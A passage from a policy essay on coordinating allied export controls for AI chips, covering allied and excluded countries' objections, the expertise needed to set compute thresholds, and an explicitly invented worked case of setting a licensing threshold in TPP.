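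Others have called for a successor to CoCom. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* took up the idea after the American controls of 2022, and Bhandari (2024), in *COCOM 2.0*, argued that a body based on CoCom could help allies and technology companies find common ground. Just Security also uses the name COCOM 2.0 for its six-member group, but membership would be voluntary and the proposal does not include CoCom's veto over individual sales. With that veto, Japan or the Netherlands could have blocked the American sale of H200s to China. The American government is unlikely to give its allies that power, since it has linked chip licences to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

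The remaining option is for governments to coordinate their national rules, as the EU states and Norway do. A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that America's allies can generally introduce some chip controls outside the multilateral bodies. But many lack two American tools: the rule on foreign goods made with American technology, and a list of companies that exporters may not supply freely. Governments could therefore adopt the same thresholds but still treat a suspicious buyer differently.

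### Objections from allies and from countries left out

Allies with large sales to China would bear much of the cost. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven losses if it wants allied controls to last. The STRIDE Act's companion, the Match Act, relies more on pressure. It would apply American law to allies' chipmaking equipment if those allies did not adopt matching controls by a deadline, which Just Security gives as 240 days and Lewis as 150.

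The Dutch cabinet opposes the Match Act as an infringement of sovereignty and fears Chinese retaliation, with some reason. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, so ASML could face an American order and a Chinese ban on obeying it. CSIS also cites Nexperia, a chip company that the Dutch government took control of in 2025, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Just Security argues that identical allied controls would remove the need for American law to apply abroad. That would solve ASML's legal problem, but China could still punish the Netherlands for imposing its own controls.

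Lewis thinks the diplomatic conditions are poor as well. European governments regard Russia as their main threat, and he says the American administration has given them reasons to doubt it on Russia and NATO. He adds that the EU sees China's export policies as a danger to European industry and does not need American threats to act on this. If he is right, governments are more likely to agree on a common assessment than on a common deadline.

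Countries outside the favoured group complain instead about quotas and conditions on buying chips. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most of them a quota of 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS later dropped the rule and gave the resulting diplomatic tension as one reason. An American draft rule of early 2026, since withdrawn, would have asked foreign operators of very large clusters to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* estimates that this would have made the clusters effectively twice as expensive.

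The November rule has revived the complaint on a smaller scale. It requires licences for five countries, including Malaysia, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the seller files monthly reports. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The evidence of diversion in the region is a reason for checks, but not for basing them on the owner's nationality, particularly as the new limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to American operators.

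*EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that EU member states disagree about joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that could affect their access to AI chips. Some want to join, while others fear becoming dependent on American technology and facing export controls that would divide the single market.

Membership can soften such objections. SIPRI points out that India and Mexico once distrusted the control bodies because they feared losing access to advanced technology, but later joined. A review that let Malaysia or Brazil see the evidence and help set the conditions would be slower, but these countries would have more reason to enforce the result.

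### Who would make each judgement

No single profession can assess compute. The tasks could be divided like this:

| Question | Main expertise | Possible existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula measure useful speed, and can a designer get around it? | Chip engineers | Industry advisers, universities, testing laboratories |
| What could someone do with a model trained on this much compute? | AI evaluators | AI security institutes, developers |
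| Would that capability change a military operation? | Military planners | Defence ministries |
| What can the target country make, rent or smuggle? | Intelligence analysts, with chip engineers | National intelligence agencies |
| What would the control cost, and whom? | Trade specialists | Trade ministries |

Governments already employ people for most of these tasks, but they are least equipped to relate compute to capability. An AI security institute can test whether a finished model can break into a simulated network, but setting an export threshold requires an estimate of how much compute another developer would need to match that model. Developers know how much compute their own training runs used, but they often keep the figures secret. An institute would need access to those figures, as well as staff who understand training methods.

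Giving the institutes this role could also make developers less willing to cooperate with them if they expect a safety test to lead to an export ban. Governments could reduce this risk by asking the institutes only for technical findings and leaving export-control officials to propose controls.

Two bills in a package introduced by US senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner would add capacity, according to the Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. One would let BIS employ up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service at a time, each for at most five years. The other would require an annual assessment of China's chips, factories, data centres and models, with a public version and possibly a secret annex. This assessment would supply much of the evidence for the deficiency criterion, and allies could check the public version against their own information.

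Twenty-five people could substantially improve a technical review. But they would be temporary employees of one government, so a multilateral group would still need a small staff of its own.

### An invented proposal from submission to decision

The countries, the procedure and all the estimates in the following case are invented. Eight governments have formed a group to assess compute. They adopt a threshold if no member objects, and each then licenses its own companies.

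In February, Country A proposes a licence requirement for anyone who rents more than 30 million TPP to customers from a target country. It has to name the military capability at stake, and it chooses a model that can break into defended networks without human help.

The group's engineers first recommend counting only 16-bit operations toward TPP. A B300's high TPP comes from operations on 4-bit numbers, which may be too imprecise for much of the training. Counting only 16-bit operations, 30 million TPP is about 1,900 H100s.

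AI evaluators then estimate that training such a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that better methods will halve this within a year. They assume that a cluster achieves 40 per cent of its rated speed. At 30 million TPP, that is 750,000 trillion operations a second, and the training takes about 27 million seconds, or 309 days. They do the same calculation for other limits:

| Threshold in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Training time now | Training time in a year |
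|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1,900 | 309 days | 154 days |
| 50 million | 3,200 | 185 days | 93 days |
| 60 million | 3,800 | 154 days | 77 days |

Military planners advise that a six-month delay would give members time to find and repair the worst weaknesses in their own networks, and that a much shorter one would be little use. Intelligence analysts report that the target country has large clusters of its own, but that its army would have to take them from important civilian projects. They have only moderate confidence in this. If they are wrong, members will lose business and the control will not cause any delay.

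In April, Country B proposes 60 million instead. Forty of its data-centre customers fall between the two figures, and most appear to be ordinary businesses. In the table, 60 million falls short of six months and 50 million just reaches it. Country B agrees to 50 million on condition that the control expires after a year unless every member votes to renew it. Nobody objects, and the group adopts the threshold in June.

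The members have agreed on a threshold, but it depends heavily on the evaluators' estimate. If the model needs only half as much computing, the delay is 93 days from the start. Even if the estimate is right, the group will have to cut the threshold to 25 million the following year to keep the same delay, just as clusters of that size become more common. Country B can block that cut by letting the control lapse.

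A customer could also rent 45 million TPP from a company in Country A and another 45 million from one in Country B, and train two parts of a project separately, without either company needing a licence. To notice the pattern, the two governments would have to compare customer records, which their privacy and trade-secret laws might not allow.
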